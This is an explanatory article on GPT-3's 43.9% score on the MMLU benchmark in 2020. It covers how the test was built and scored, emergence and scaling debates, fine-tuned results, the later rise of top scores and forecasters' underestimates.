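# GPT-3's 43.9% Score on the MMLU Benchmark in 2020

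## The test and the model in 2020

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, answered 43.9% of the questions correctly on a multiple-choice test called MMLU. Random guessing among the four options scores 25%.

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that has learned to predict text. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), a paper by Dan Hendrycks of the University of California, Berkeley, and six co-authors, introduced the MMLU test and gave it its name. Over the next few years, developers quoted MMLU scores for most of the large models they released, and GPT-3's result is the usual starting point for comparison.

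### Why researchers wanted another test

In 2018 and 2019, researchers usually compared language models using GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of short English tasks. A model had to judge, for instance, whether a film review was favorable or whether one sentence followed from another. Models passed the human score on GLUE within about a year of its release. A harder set, SuperGLUE, came out in 2019, and within about a year models had nearly matched the human score on it. Once every strong model scores about as well as a person, a test no longer distinguishes between them.

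The other complaint, which did more to shape MMLU, was that GLUE and SuperGLUE mostly measure skill with language, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. Most literate adults can do this, and the facts they need are usually in the question or are common knowledge. But by 2020 developers were training models on Wikipedia, thousands of books and a large part of the web. A model trained that way might have picked up a fair amount of pharmacology or contract law, but GLUE could not measure that knowledge.

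### What is in MMLU

Hendrycks and his co-authors based the test on exams. Undergraduate and graduate students collected 15,908 questions in 57 subjects by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam. Each question has four options and one right answer. The questions are all text because GPT-3 and similar models could only process text. The authors sorted the subjects into four groups.

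| Group | Number of subjects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| STEM (science, technology, engineering, mathematics) | 19 | Abstract algebra, astronomy, machine learning |
| Humanities | 13 | Philosophy, formal logic, professional law |
| Social sciences | 12 | Econometrics, sociology, US foreign policy |
| Other | 13 | Professional medicine, accounting, nutrition |

MMLU groups its subjects loosely. Anatomy counts as STEM, for example, while clinical knowledge and medical genetics fall under "other". A model's average for "other" therefore combines its scores on medical subjects, marketing, and a miscellaneous subject that includes agriculture and pop culture.

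Twenty-five of the subjects have a level in their names. One is elementary (mathematics), fourteen are high school, six are college and four are professional: accounting, law, medicine and psychology. Some fields appear at more than one level. Psychology, for instance, is tested both at the high school level and at the level a practitioner needs for a license. The other 32 subjects have no stated level, and a few of them are unlike ordinary exam subjects. "Moral scenarios", for example, tests whether a model can recognize wrongdoing such as violence or theft in short descriptions of what someone did.

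One question asks how many chromosomes a human somatic cell (any body cell other than an egg or sperm) contains. The answer is 46, but GPT-3 chose 23, the number of chromosome pairs, which a student who half remembers the lesson could easily pick too. The question is a good example of what the test was meant to measure, because its wording doesn't help a reader who has never learned the fact. Other subjects require some reasoning as well as recall. Elementary mathematics includes word problems and remainders, and formal logic includes propositions to analyze.

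The MMLU questions are divided into three sets. The first has five questions per subject, 285 in all, which serve as solved examples to show to a model. The second is a validation set of roughly 1,500 questions, which developers can use to choose settings before the real test. The test itself has about 14,000 questions, with at least 100 in every subject.

A hundred questions is a small sample. If a model has a 44% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, its score on 100 questions will fall between about 34% and 54% about 95% of the time. On 14,000 questions, the same calculation gives a margin of less than one point either way. Sampling error therefore has little effect on the overall figure of 43.9%, but a score in one of the smallest subjects could easily be off by several points.

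### GPT-3, and three ways to test a model

OpenAI announced GPT-3 on May 28, 2020, a little over three months before the MMLU paper appeared. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in a huge body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that can be changed, to make its predictions slightly better. Researchers use the number of parameters as a measure of a model's size. The largest version of GPT-3 has 175 billion, compared with about 1.5 billion for its predecessor, GPT-2.

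Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language models are few-shot learners*, described GPT-3 as ten times the size of any earlier "non-sparse" model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every word. But their main claim was about how people could use such a model. The standard practice at the time was fine-tuning, in which a developer took a model that had already learned from general text and trained it further on thousands or tens of thousands of examples of one task. This changed the model's parameters, and each new task required a new set of examples. People can usually pick up a language task from simple instructions or a few examples, and Brown and colleagues wanted to see how far a large enough model could do the same.

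Researchers gave GPT-3 each task in the prompt, the text that a user gives the model to continue. A few-shot prompt contains a handful of solved examples before the case to solve, while a zero-shot prompt contains none. In few-shot testing on MMLU, the prompt contained up to five solved questions from a subject, then a new question from the same subject. GPT-3's choice among the four options counted as its answer. Its parameters did not change during testing, so it carried nothing over from one question to the next.

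Five examples probably do little to help a model answer virology questions beyond making the format clear. In the conference version of the MMLU paper, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3's accuracy rose as they added examples, but that its zero-shot accuracy was only somewhat below its accuracy with five. Most of the information GPT-3 used to answer the questions must have come from its original training.

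MMLU was deliberately built without a large bank of training questions written in the same manner as its test questions. Most earlier benchmarks had one, and a model could profit from quirks in how the writers phrased things. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced MMLU, argues that people learn a subject mainly by reading about it and hearing others discuss it, and only a little from practice tests. Its example is law, which nobody could learn in full from practice questions alone. Fewer than 5,000 questions are available from the multistate bar exam, which American lawyers take to qualify, whereas a single legal encyclopedia runs to 164 volumes.

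Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether training on more legal text would raise a model's law score. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, on about 2,000 extra law questions, and it scored 32.8% on MMLU's professional law subject. When they first trained the model on some 1.6 million summaries of legal cases and then fine-tuned it, it scored 36.1%. Because the gain was only about three points, they concluded that more text on the right topic might not be enough to raise scores by much. RoBERTa-base is limited evidence for that conclusion. It has 125 million parameters, about one for every 1,400 in GPT-3, and a model that small may be unable to learn much law regardless of how much legal text it is trained on.

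The sizes of the GPT-3 models are also somewhat uncertain. OpenAI sold access to four of them through its API, an interface that lets outside programs send text to a model, but did not say how large each one was. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, ran all four on standard tests and compared the results with the scores OpenAI had published for each size of GPT-3. The top model, Davinci, appears to have the full 175 billion parameters. It scored 78.1% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a short passage, close to the 78.9% OpenAI published for the 175-billion-parameter model.

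The stated sizes don't fit so well for the smaller models. The smallest GPT-3 in the MMLU results is listed at 2.7 billion parameters. But Ada, the smallest API model, scored 43.4% on HellaSwag, close to the 43.6% OpenAI reported for a model of 350 million parameters and far below the 62.8% for one of 2.7 billion. If Ada was the model tested on MMLU, it was about an eighth of the listed size. EleutherAI called the match suggestive rather than ironclad, since OpenAI may have kept adjusting the models it sold. The discrepancy doesn't affect the 43.9% score, but it matters for estimating from the MMLU results how quickly scores rise with size.

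### The three versions of the paper

The result "at launch" depends on the version of the paper. The submission record for *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* lists three versions, dated September 7, 2020, September 21, 2020 and January 12, 2021. The third is the paper for the 2021 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference.

The 43.9% score was already in the first version of the MMLU paper. Import AI (2020), a newsletter by Jack Clark, who co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, covered the test on September 14, a week before the second version of the MMLU paper appeared. Clark listed the largest GPT-3 at 43.9% and the smallest at 25.9%. T5, a general-purpose language model from Google, scored 24.8%, which is no better than guessing. UnifiedQA, a version of T5 fine-tuned on a range of other question-answering datasets, scored 38.5%.

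The first version's description of the test includes no human results to compare with these scores, but the third version's includes two. Crowd workers without special training, recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, got 34.5%. Specialists answering in their own fields would get an estimated 89.8%, a figure based largely on the results of people who had taken the real exams. GPT-3 was therefore about nine points ahead of the crowd workers and 46 points behind the experts. Clark's readers in September could compare GPT-3 only with guessing and with other models, so accounts of the launch that say it beat ordinary people rely on a figure that was published later.

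UnifiedQA also effectively caught up with GPT-3. It trailed by more than five points in September, but in the conference version a UnifiedQA model with only 3 billion parameters, less than a fiftieth of GPT-3's size, scored 43.7%. Part of the rise may be due to formatting. Hendrycks and colleagues note that UnifiedQA is sensitive to how the question is laid out, and that omitting the end-of-text marker lowers its score by several points. Still, fine-tuning on other question sets had brought UnifiedQA to about the score GPT-3 reached with five examples and no further training.

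## How the 43.9% was measured and what it contained

### One question, step by step

Each prompt to GPT-3 began with a line introducing multiple-choice questions, with answers, about a named subject. Next came five solved examples, which were the same for every question in that subject, and then the new question. The prompt ended with the word "Answer:".

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* includes an example from high school mathematics, with two solved questions followed by a new one. One solved question asks how many numbers are in the list from 25 to 100, and gives the answer as B, 76. In the new question, four daps equal seven yaps, five yaps equal three baps, and the model has to convert 42 baps into daps. 42 baps equal 70 yaps, or 40 daps, so the correct answer was option C, which GPT-3 chose.

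A student would probably write down the 70 on the way to the 40, but GPT-3 could not write out any intermediate steps. After "Answer:" the model assigned a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The researchers compared only the probabilities for "A", "B", "C" and "D" and took the highest as the model's answer. Any calculation therefore had to happen inside the model before it output these probabilities.

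Under this rule, a correct answer counts the same whether the model gave that letter slightly more probability than the other three or nearly all of it. The rule also always produces one of the four letters, so a model that cannot process the question format will still score about 25%, as will a model that can process the format but has none of the knowledge being tested. The score alone cannot distinguish these two cases, which matters for the smaller GPT-3 models.

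### What 43.9% amounts to

Suppose GPT-3 knew the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guessed at random on the rest. Its expected score would be *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Setting that equal to 0.439 gives *k* = (0.439 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 25%. On this simple model, GPT-3 knew about a quarter of the answers and got the other 19 points by guessing. The same formula gives about 13% for the crowd workers and 86% for the expert estimate.

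Test-takers can also have partial knowledge. If GPT-3 could never identify the right answer outright but could rule out two of the four options on about three quarters of the questions, it would score 43.9% by guessing among the remaining options. It had also learned some falsehoods, as with the chromosomes, and relying on a falsehood lowers the score more than guessing does. The 25% is therefore best read as a correction for guessing, not as an estimate of how many facts the model had stored.

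GPT-3 scored 18.9 points above the 25% expected from guessing, while the expert estimate of 89.8% is 64.8 points above it. GPT-3 was therefore about 29% of the way from chance to the expert estimate. The ratio of the raw scores, 43.9 to 89.8, is almost half because it includes the 25 points expected from guessing.

How the researchers averaged the scores also affects the figure slightly. GPT-3 scored 40.8% in the humanities, 50.4% in the social sciences, 36.7% in STEM and 48.8% in "other". The plain mean of those four scores is 44.2%, while weighting each group by its number of subjects gives 43.3%. The published 43.9% is an average over all the questions, so subjects with more questions count for more. Other evaluation programs may average differently.

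### Strong and weak subjects

GPT-3 did best on US foreign policy, at 69%, and worst on college chemistry, at 26%. If the chemistry test had close to the minimum of 100 questions, 26% is indistinguishable from guessing. Nine of the ten lowest scores were in STEM subjects that involve mathematics or calculation. Scores on professional law and moral scenarios were also very low, though neither subject requires arithmetic.

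GPT-3 scored higher on college medicine (47.4%) and college mathematics (35.0%) than on elementary mathematics (29.9%), which would be odd for a person. The gap of about five points between the two mathematics subjects could easily be chance, given the number of questions in each. The 17-point gap between college medicine and elementary mathematics is much harder to explain by chance.

Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 picked up facts more readily than procedures. They tested this with the order of operations in arithmetic, which American schoolchildren learn as PEMDAS (parentheses, exponents, multiplication, division, addition, subtraction). GPT-3 could complete the list correctly, but it answered 3 when given (1 + 1) × 2.

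The test format made GPT-3's weakness in mathematics look worse because the model had to answer without any working. A person who had to answer a word problem instantly would also do badly. Elementary mathematics has word problems that take several steps, while college medicine covers introductory biochemistry and sociology, where a student can often recall the answer in one. The low mathematics scores therefore don't show how well GPT-3 would have done if it could have worked through the problems.

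GPT-3 scored about 37.7% with no solved examples in the prompt. Adding examples raised the score by roughly six points, which made up a third of its final lead over random guessing.

### Confidence

Hendrycks and colleagues also used the probabilities that decided GPT-3's answers to measure its confidence. They compared its average confidence with its accuracy in each subject to see whether it was well calibrated. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives its answers a 70% probability.

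Without solved examples, GPT-3's average confidence in a subject differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points, and the correlation between the two across subjects was 0.63. With solved examples, in the run that produced the 43.9%, the largest gap fell to 14 points and the correlation rose to 0.81. The 24-point gap cited in the paper's introduction comes from the zero-shot test, on which GPT-3 scored 37.7%.

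A correlation of 0.81 means that GPT-3 was generally more confident in the subjects it was better at. But the correlation is between averages for whole subjects, so it is little help in deciding whether to trust any one answer. GPT-3 gave its wrong answer to the chromosome question with 97.5% confidence. The researchers found that many of its other confident mistakes were, like this one, correct answers to a slightly different question.

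### The jump with model size

The three smaller GPT-3 models all scored about the same as random guessing, and the largest scored 18 points higher. The table gives each model's results by group and two figures for its size.

| API model | Size in the MMLU paper | EleutherAI's estimate | Humanities | Social sciences | STEM | Other | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2.7 billion | 350 million | 24.4 | 30.9 | 26.0 | 24.1 | 25.9 |
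| Babbage | 6.7 billion | 1.3 billion | 26.1 | 21.6 | 25.6 | 25.5 | 24.9 |
| Curie | 13 billion | 6.7 billion | 27.1 | 25.6 | 24.3 | 26.5 | 26.0 |
| Davinci | 175 billion | 175 billion | 40.8 | 50.4 | 36.7 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

On older tests such as HellaSwag, unlike on MMLU, small models started well above chance and scores rose more steadily with model size. MMLU became a standard example in the debate about how abilities appear in language models.

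Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not predict it. They plotted MMLU scores for GPT-3 and DeepMind's later models Gopher and Chinchilla. Models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing on average, while those with 70 to 280 billion did far better. They called the result striking because it could mean that answering knowledge questions across many fields requires a model above a certain size.

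The GPT-3 results are weak evidence for a threshold because they include no model between Davinci, the largest, and the next one down. Davinci is 13 times the size of that model by the paper's labels, and 26 times by EleutherAI's estimates. OpenAI's index of its models seems to support EleutherAI's estimates. A user who quoted the index on the company's forum, in the thread *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?*, gave Curie as 6.7 billion parameters and Babbage as 1 billion. Scores could have climbed gradually within that gap, and a graph of only four models would still show a leap.

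#### Does the scoring create the jump?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected more generally that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while smooth metrics show smooth improvement (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025). Suppose a task requires a ten-digit answer and gives no credit for a partly correct one. A model that gets each digit right half the time will almost never get all ten. At 80% per digit it succeeds on 11% of attempts, and at 95% on 60%, so steady improvement on each digit makes the score appear to jump suddenly.

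I find this convincing for long answers but much less so for MMLU, where the answer is one letter and there is nothing to multiply. Right-or-wrong scoring still hides some progress, because a model gets no credit for raising the correct option from last place to a close second. But models should start getting different questions right at different sizes, so the curve averaged over 14,000 questions should be fairly smooth unless something changes on most of them at once. Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that a lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation for jumps, because they also occurred on tasks where the model only had to choose among options.

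Later researchers tested the objection on MMLU directly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a comparison of partly trained models on three measures. One was ordinary accuracy and another was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The last was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options:

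Brier score = (1/*N*) Σᵢ Σⱼ (*y*ᵢⱼ − *ŷ*ᵢⱼ)²

Here *N* is the number of questions, *ŷ*ᵢⱼ is the probability the model gives to option *j* of question *i*, and *y*ᵢⱼ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. A model scores 0 if it puts 100% on the correct option every time, and 0.75 if it always puts 25% on each of four options. GPT-3's answer to the chromosome question would score about 1.9, close to the worst possible score of 2.

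All three measures stayed flat and then improved sharply, so right-or-wrong scoring alone doesn't explain the jump on MMLU. The jump came when the model's pretraining loss, its average error in predicting text, fell below a certain level. This is a different kind of threshold from the one Wei and colleagues had in mind. A small model with enough training can reach the same loss as a larger one, so the result gives no particular reason to think that 175 billion parameters were necessary.

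#### Does the format create it?

The model's ability to handle the multiple-choice format might change on most questions at once. To score above chance, a model needs both some knowledge of the subject and the ability to match that knowledge to the letters A to D.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied how models acquire this skill. They took two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random numbers. They then retrained the models on mixtures of news text and MMLU-style training questions, 80 times for each mixture, changing only the random starting numbers.

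When 5% of the mixture was MMLU material, most copies of the smaller model scored close to 0% because they failed to handle the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the copies split into two clusters, one scoring near 0% and the other 25% or more. Once the share passed 20%, all 80 copies scored around chance or better. The larger model reached that point at a 10% share. The split at 10% remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error.

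So two copies of the same model, trained on the same data, could end up on opposite sides of the jump by luck. Models were more likely to end up on the better side if they were larger or were given more examples. OpenAI offered only one model of each size for the MMLU test, and another training run of Curie might conceivably have scored higher.

This result should be applied to GPT-3 with caution. Zhao and colleagues used tiny, deliberately damaged models, few of which scored much above 25%, so the experiment mostly tested whether models could learn to answer at all. A model that failed their test scored 0%, but under the rule used for GPT-3 it would have scored about 25%, as the three smaller GPT-3 models did.

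The group scores may reflect the same problem. Ada scored 30.9% in the social sciences and Babbage 21.6%. That group had at least 1,200 questions, so random guessing would very rarely produce scores so far from 25%. A model that favored one letter regardless of the question could, if the right answers were unevenly spread over the letters. I don't know whether this happened, but it would fit models that had not learned that the letters stood for the answer choices.

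### Fine-tuning and the 53.9%

If the smaller models contained more knowledge than their scores reflected, a little training in answering questions should have raised those scores a lot. The results for fine-tuned models suggest that it did.

| Model | Parameters | Humanities | Social sciences | STEM | Other | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 1.5 billion | 32.8 | 33.3 | 30.2 | 33.1 | 32.4 |
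| UnifiedQA, September 2020 | 3 billion | 38.0 | 41.5 | 32.2 | 42.1 | 38.5 |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned | 6.7 billion | 42.1 | 49.2 | 35.1 | 46.9 | 43.2 |
| GPT-3, few-shot | 175 billion | 40.8 | 50.4 | 36.7 | 48.8 | 43.9 |
| UnifiedQA, January 2021 | 11 billion | 45.6 | 56.6 | 40.2 | 54.6 | 48.9 |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned | 175 billion | 52.5 | 63.9 | 41.4 | 57.9 | 53.9 |

Even the smallest UnifiedQA model, with 60 million parameters, scored about 30%, ahead of the three smaller GPT-3 models. GPT-2 reached 32.4% after Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned it on UnifiedQA's multiple-choice questions and on MMLU's example and validation questions. Both were fine-tuned, unlike the few-shot GPT-3 models, and both beat guessing with a small fraction of the largest GPT-3's 175 billion parameters.

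GPT-3 had the highest score in the paper's results table until the January 2021 version added UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model that scored 48.9%, five points higher. UnifiedQA answered 82.5% of the marketing questions correctly.

The comparison between GPT-3 and UnifiedQA is a little uneven. UnifiedQA writes its answer as text, and the researchers credited it with whichever option shared the most tokens with that text. It also had the advantage of fine-tuning on other question sets. The result is a fair measure of what fine-tuning can do for a modest model, but weaker evidence of which model had learned more from its original training.

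The two fine-tuned GPT-3 scores, 43.2% and 53.9%, come from the leaderboard in MMLU's own code repository. Neither the first version of the MMLU paper nor the January 2021 version includes them. They were public by July 2022, but the leaderboard does not list who trained the models, when, or on what data. It credits the scores to the original GPT-3 paper, but that paper predates MMLU and so cannot be their source.

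I know of no source that gives the missing details. OpenAI opened fine-tuning to all its API customers in December 2021 (*Customizing GPT‑3 for your application*, 2021), but some customers were already using it by then, so someone could have run the test earlier. The training data may have been the same questions that Hendrycks and colleagues used for GPT-2, but that is a guess. Anyone who quotes 53.9% as GPT-3's score at launch is mixing a later, undocumented result with the 2020 paper.

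The 43.2% is the more interesting of the two scores, if it is sound. The leaderboard lists that model at 6.7 billion parameters, which makes it Babbage by the paper's labels or Curie by EleutherAI's estimate. With solved examples but no fine-tuning, Babbage scored 24.9% and Curie 26.0%, both close to the 25% expected from guessing among four choices. Fine-tuning therefore added 17 or 18 points, compared with 10 for the largest model, and brought the smaller model within a point of the few-shot score of a model 26 times its size.

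Fine-tuning can teach facts as well as format, and nobody can say how much of the gain came from each without seeing the training data. But a few thousand practice questions could hardly cover 57 subjects, and RoBERTa, a small model, had gained little from far more material in the experiment with legal text. If the training set had only a few thousand questions, the smaller GPT-3 probably already had most of the knowledge it needed for its 43.2% when it scored 25%.

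## From 43.9% to the top of the scale

### What people expected in 2020

Early press coverage treated 43.9% as a failing grade. In Synced's *New Multitask Benchmark*, published two days after the paper, the reporter called GPT-3 "a bit daft" under a headline saying that even the best language models "Don't Have a Clue What They're Doing". Jack Clark was kinder in Import AI, where he wrote, "Quite smart for a machine, quite dumb for a human".

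In the conference version of *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks and his co-authors called the test likely to be "an enduring and informative goalpost", because a model would need broad knowledge and expert-level problem solving to do well. They also doubted that bigger models would be enough. Models with trillions of parameters would be very expensive. By the estimates of the time, a model ten times larger also needed about five times as much training text, which might run short because people have written far less about obscure fields than about everyday life.

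### The climb

The best published score was above 67% within eighteen months of that version and above 86% a year later. The table lists the main steps. Hendrycks and his co-authors measured GPT-3's score, and the other scores come from the models' developers.

| Date | Model | Parameters | Score | Test method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 43.9% | Five examples, direct answer |
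| December 2021 | Gopher | 280 billion | 60.0% | Five examples, direct answer |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 67.5% | Five examples, direct answer |
| October 2022 | Flan-PaLM | 540 billion | 75.2% | Five examples, written reasoning, majority vote |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Not disclosed | 86.4% | Five examples |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra | Not disclosed | 90.0% | Written reasoning, 32 samples |
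| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not disclosed | 90.4% | Five examples, written reasoning |
| September 2024 | o1 | Not disclosed | 92.3% | Long reasoning, one attempt |

From September 7, 2020, the best score rose by about 1.1 points a month up to Gopher and 1.3 points a month up to Chinchilla. Jacob Steinhardt, one of MMLU's authors, later used a table that dates GPT-3's score to July 22, 2020, more than six weeks before the test was public. July 22 is probably when the GPT-3 paper was last revised. Counting from that date lowers both rates by about 0.1 points a month.

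Publication dates also lag behind training. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020 but published its results a year later. A model that could score 60% therefore existed within about four months of MMLU's release.

#### More parameters and better text

Gopher had 1.6 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and trained on the same amount of text, about 300 billion tokens, but the text was different. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes removing low-quality, repetitive and duplicate documents from Gopher's training collection. Books made up 27% of Gopher's training text, compared with 16% of GPT-3's.

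Rae and colleagues also trained smaller models, with up to 7.1 billion parameters, on the same text to see what size alone contributed. Gopher did much better than these models in medicine, the humanities and the social sciences. It gained little in mathematics and logic, and did worse than a smaller model on MMLU's high school mathematics. The researchers credited both size and data for Gopher's lead over earlier models.

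Gopher's gains over GPT-3 were uneven in the same way. It scored 21.5 points higher in the social sciences but only 10.7 points higher in STEM, based on the group scores in the code repository for *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*.

#### More text per parameter

Chinchilla is the most instructive step, because DeepMind gave it the same computing budget as Gopher and a quarter of the parameters. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find the best way of dividing a fixed budget between size and text. One of their three methods fitted the model's loss, or prediction error, to this formula:

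*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, since text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more tokens. Training takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger model must train on fewer tokens. Past some point, making the model larger raises the third term more than it lowers the second.

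All three methods indicated that model size and the amount of training text should grow in roughly equal proportion. Earlier work had recommended that a developer with ten times the computing budget make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. By the new estimate, each should grow about 3.2 times. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter and Gopher on about one. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter.

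Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects and did worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. It scored above 90% on four subjects, including US foreign policy. The gains were similar across the four subject groups, between 7.4 and 7.8 points in each. Hoffmann and colleagues had also made a few other changes, including a different way of splitting text into tokens that helped with mathematics and chemistry, so the extra training text may not explain all of the improvement.

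Training Chinchilla took a little under twice as much computation as training GPT-3 by the 6*ND* formula, and that was enough to raise the score by almost 24 points. The doubts about scaling in the MMLU paper were reasonable given the estimates its authors had, but those estimates overstated how large a model had to be.

#### Instructions and written reasoning

Google built Flan-PaLM by fine-tuning PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, on about 1,800 tasks phrased as instructions. The tasks did not include MMLU. PaLM had scored 69.3% with five examples, and fine-tuning raised its score to 72.2%. The last three points came from chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Google had Flan-PaLM do this several times for each question and took the most common answer.

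GPT-4 then raised the top score by 11 points in five months. OpenAI disclosed neither its size nor its training data, so outsiders can't work out how much each contributed to the gain, as they can for Chinchilla. OpenAI reported that the later training on human feedback made little difference to GPT-4's exam results, which suggests that the original training on text was the main cause.

Gemini Ultra's 90.0% was the first score above 90%, but it depended on reasoning and repeated sampling. When the model answered directly after seeing five examples, it scored 83.7%, below GPT-4. OpenAI took reasoning further by training o1 to reason at length before answering, which matters most for the multi-step calculations that GPT-3 had to do without writing out any steps. OpenAI had the publicly available model with the highest MMLU score when Metaculus' public forecasting question *On January 1, 2025,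 which frontier AI lab* (2024) came due.

Progress had slowed sharply by then. The best score rose 18.9 points in the year between Chinchilla and GPT-4, but only 5.9 points in the eighteen months between GPT-4 and o1. Most of the remaining points were out of reach because some of the answer keys are wrong.

### What forecasters predicted

Several groups of forecasters put numbers on MMLU progress in advance, and most of them guessed far too low.

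In August 2021 Steinhardt's research group commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Participants gave probability distributions for the best score on each of four benchmarks, including MMLU, on June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. On average, the 73 forecasters expected the best MMLU score to be 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023.

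Gopher passed the first forecast figure six months early, and Chinchilla passed the second fifteen months early. The result for June 2022, 67.5%, was in the far tail of the combined forecast. The website's limit on how wide a distribution participants could enter may partly explain this. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, later estimated a chance of about 40% that his own 90% range would have included the result without the limit. The limit doesn't explain why the central estimate was ten points too low.

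In July 2022, after an hour's discussion with his group, Steinhardt made his own forecast for June 2023, with a median of 82%. He based it partly on Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical and scientific text, which scored 75.0% on MMLU's STEM subjects, compared with Chinchilla's 54.9%. STEM accounts for 19 of the 57 subjects, so a model that combined the strengths of the two would score 6.7 points more than Chinchilla overall (20.1 × 19/57), or 74.2%. Steinhardt then allowed for further progress at three quarters of the earlier pace, and for an 18% chance that nobody would publish a better general model in time.

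Hypermind's median for the same date was 72.5%, less than the two existing models would have scored in combination. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, which was at the 66th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and far outside Hypermind's. Steinhardt had been right that general improvements to language models would matter more than work aimed at MMLU. He had also expected better chain-of-thought prompting to contribute, but GPT-4 got its score without it.

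A straight-line extrapolation would have been more accurate than any of the forecasters. Extending the average rate of improvement between GPT-3 and Chinchilla by another fifteen months gives about 86.5% for June 2023, almost exactly GPT-4's score. The match is partly luck. The same line passes 100% in May 2024, so the forecasters had good reason to expect a slowdown eventually, but they expected it about two years too soon.

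The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, shows the same bias in a different group. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants included specialists in the subjects covered and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate predictions. They forecast individually and also tried to persuade one another.

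Participants in the tournament forecast MMLU scores for 2024. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave the actual outcome a probability of 7.2%, and the specialists gave it 25%. Both groups also underestimated progress on a test of competition mathematics and a test of reading long passages. They gave even lower odds to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, with superforecasters at 2.3% and the specialists at 8.6%.

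The superforecasters' poor performance was specific to AI. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which ranged from renewable energy to nuclear weapons. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple extrapolation of existing trends.

### How small a model can match GPT-3

As the best scores rose, the model size needed to score 43.9% fell. UnifiedQA, with 3 billion parameters, had come within a fraction of a point of that score after fine-tuning on other question sets. Models of similar size without such fine-tuning took a few years longer to do as well.

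Meta's LLaMA reached 46.9% with 13 billion parameters in February 2023, and Llama 2 reached 45.3% with 7 billion that July. In June 2024 Alibaba reported 45.4% for Qwen2-0.5B, which can run on a phone. It has about half a billion parameters, roughly 1/350 as many as GPT-3. Its 2025 successor, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 52.8%.

These developers trained their models on far more tokens per parameter than Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended in the Chinchilla paper. Alibaba trained Qwen2-0.5B on 12 trillion tokens, about 24,000 per parameter. This approach uses more training computation than necessary to reach a given score, but a small model is much cheaper to run. Even so, the 6*ND* formula puts Qwen2-0.5B's training at about a ninth of GPT-3's computation. Better-chosen text probably explains much of the difference. Some of it may come from training on multiple-choice questions, or from MMLU questions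 that were in the training text by 2024.

The result also shows that a few billion parameters are enough to hold the knowledge, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the apparent threshold in the original GPT-3 scores, where only the largest of the four models beat guessing.

### When a test is saturated

People usually call a benchmark saturated when the best models all score near the top. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation more exactly, as the point where the leading models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are near the highest anyone has observed on the test. Under this definition, a benchmark can be saturated before models match human experts, and it can remain unsaturated after two models beat them if those models' scores still differ clearly.

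Their index starts with the gap between the best model's score, *s*₁, and the fifth-best, *s*₅. It divides the gap by its standard error, a measure of how much the gap could vary by chance:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*]

*S* = exp(−*R*²)

Here *n* is the number of test questions. *S* is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues call values from 0.7 to 0.9 high saturation and values above 0.9 very high.

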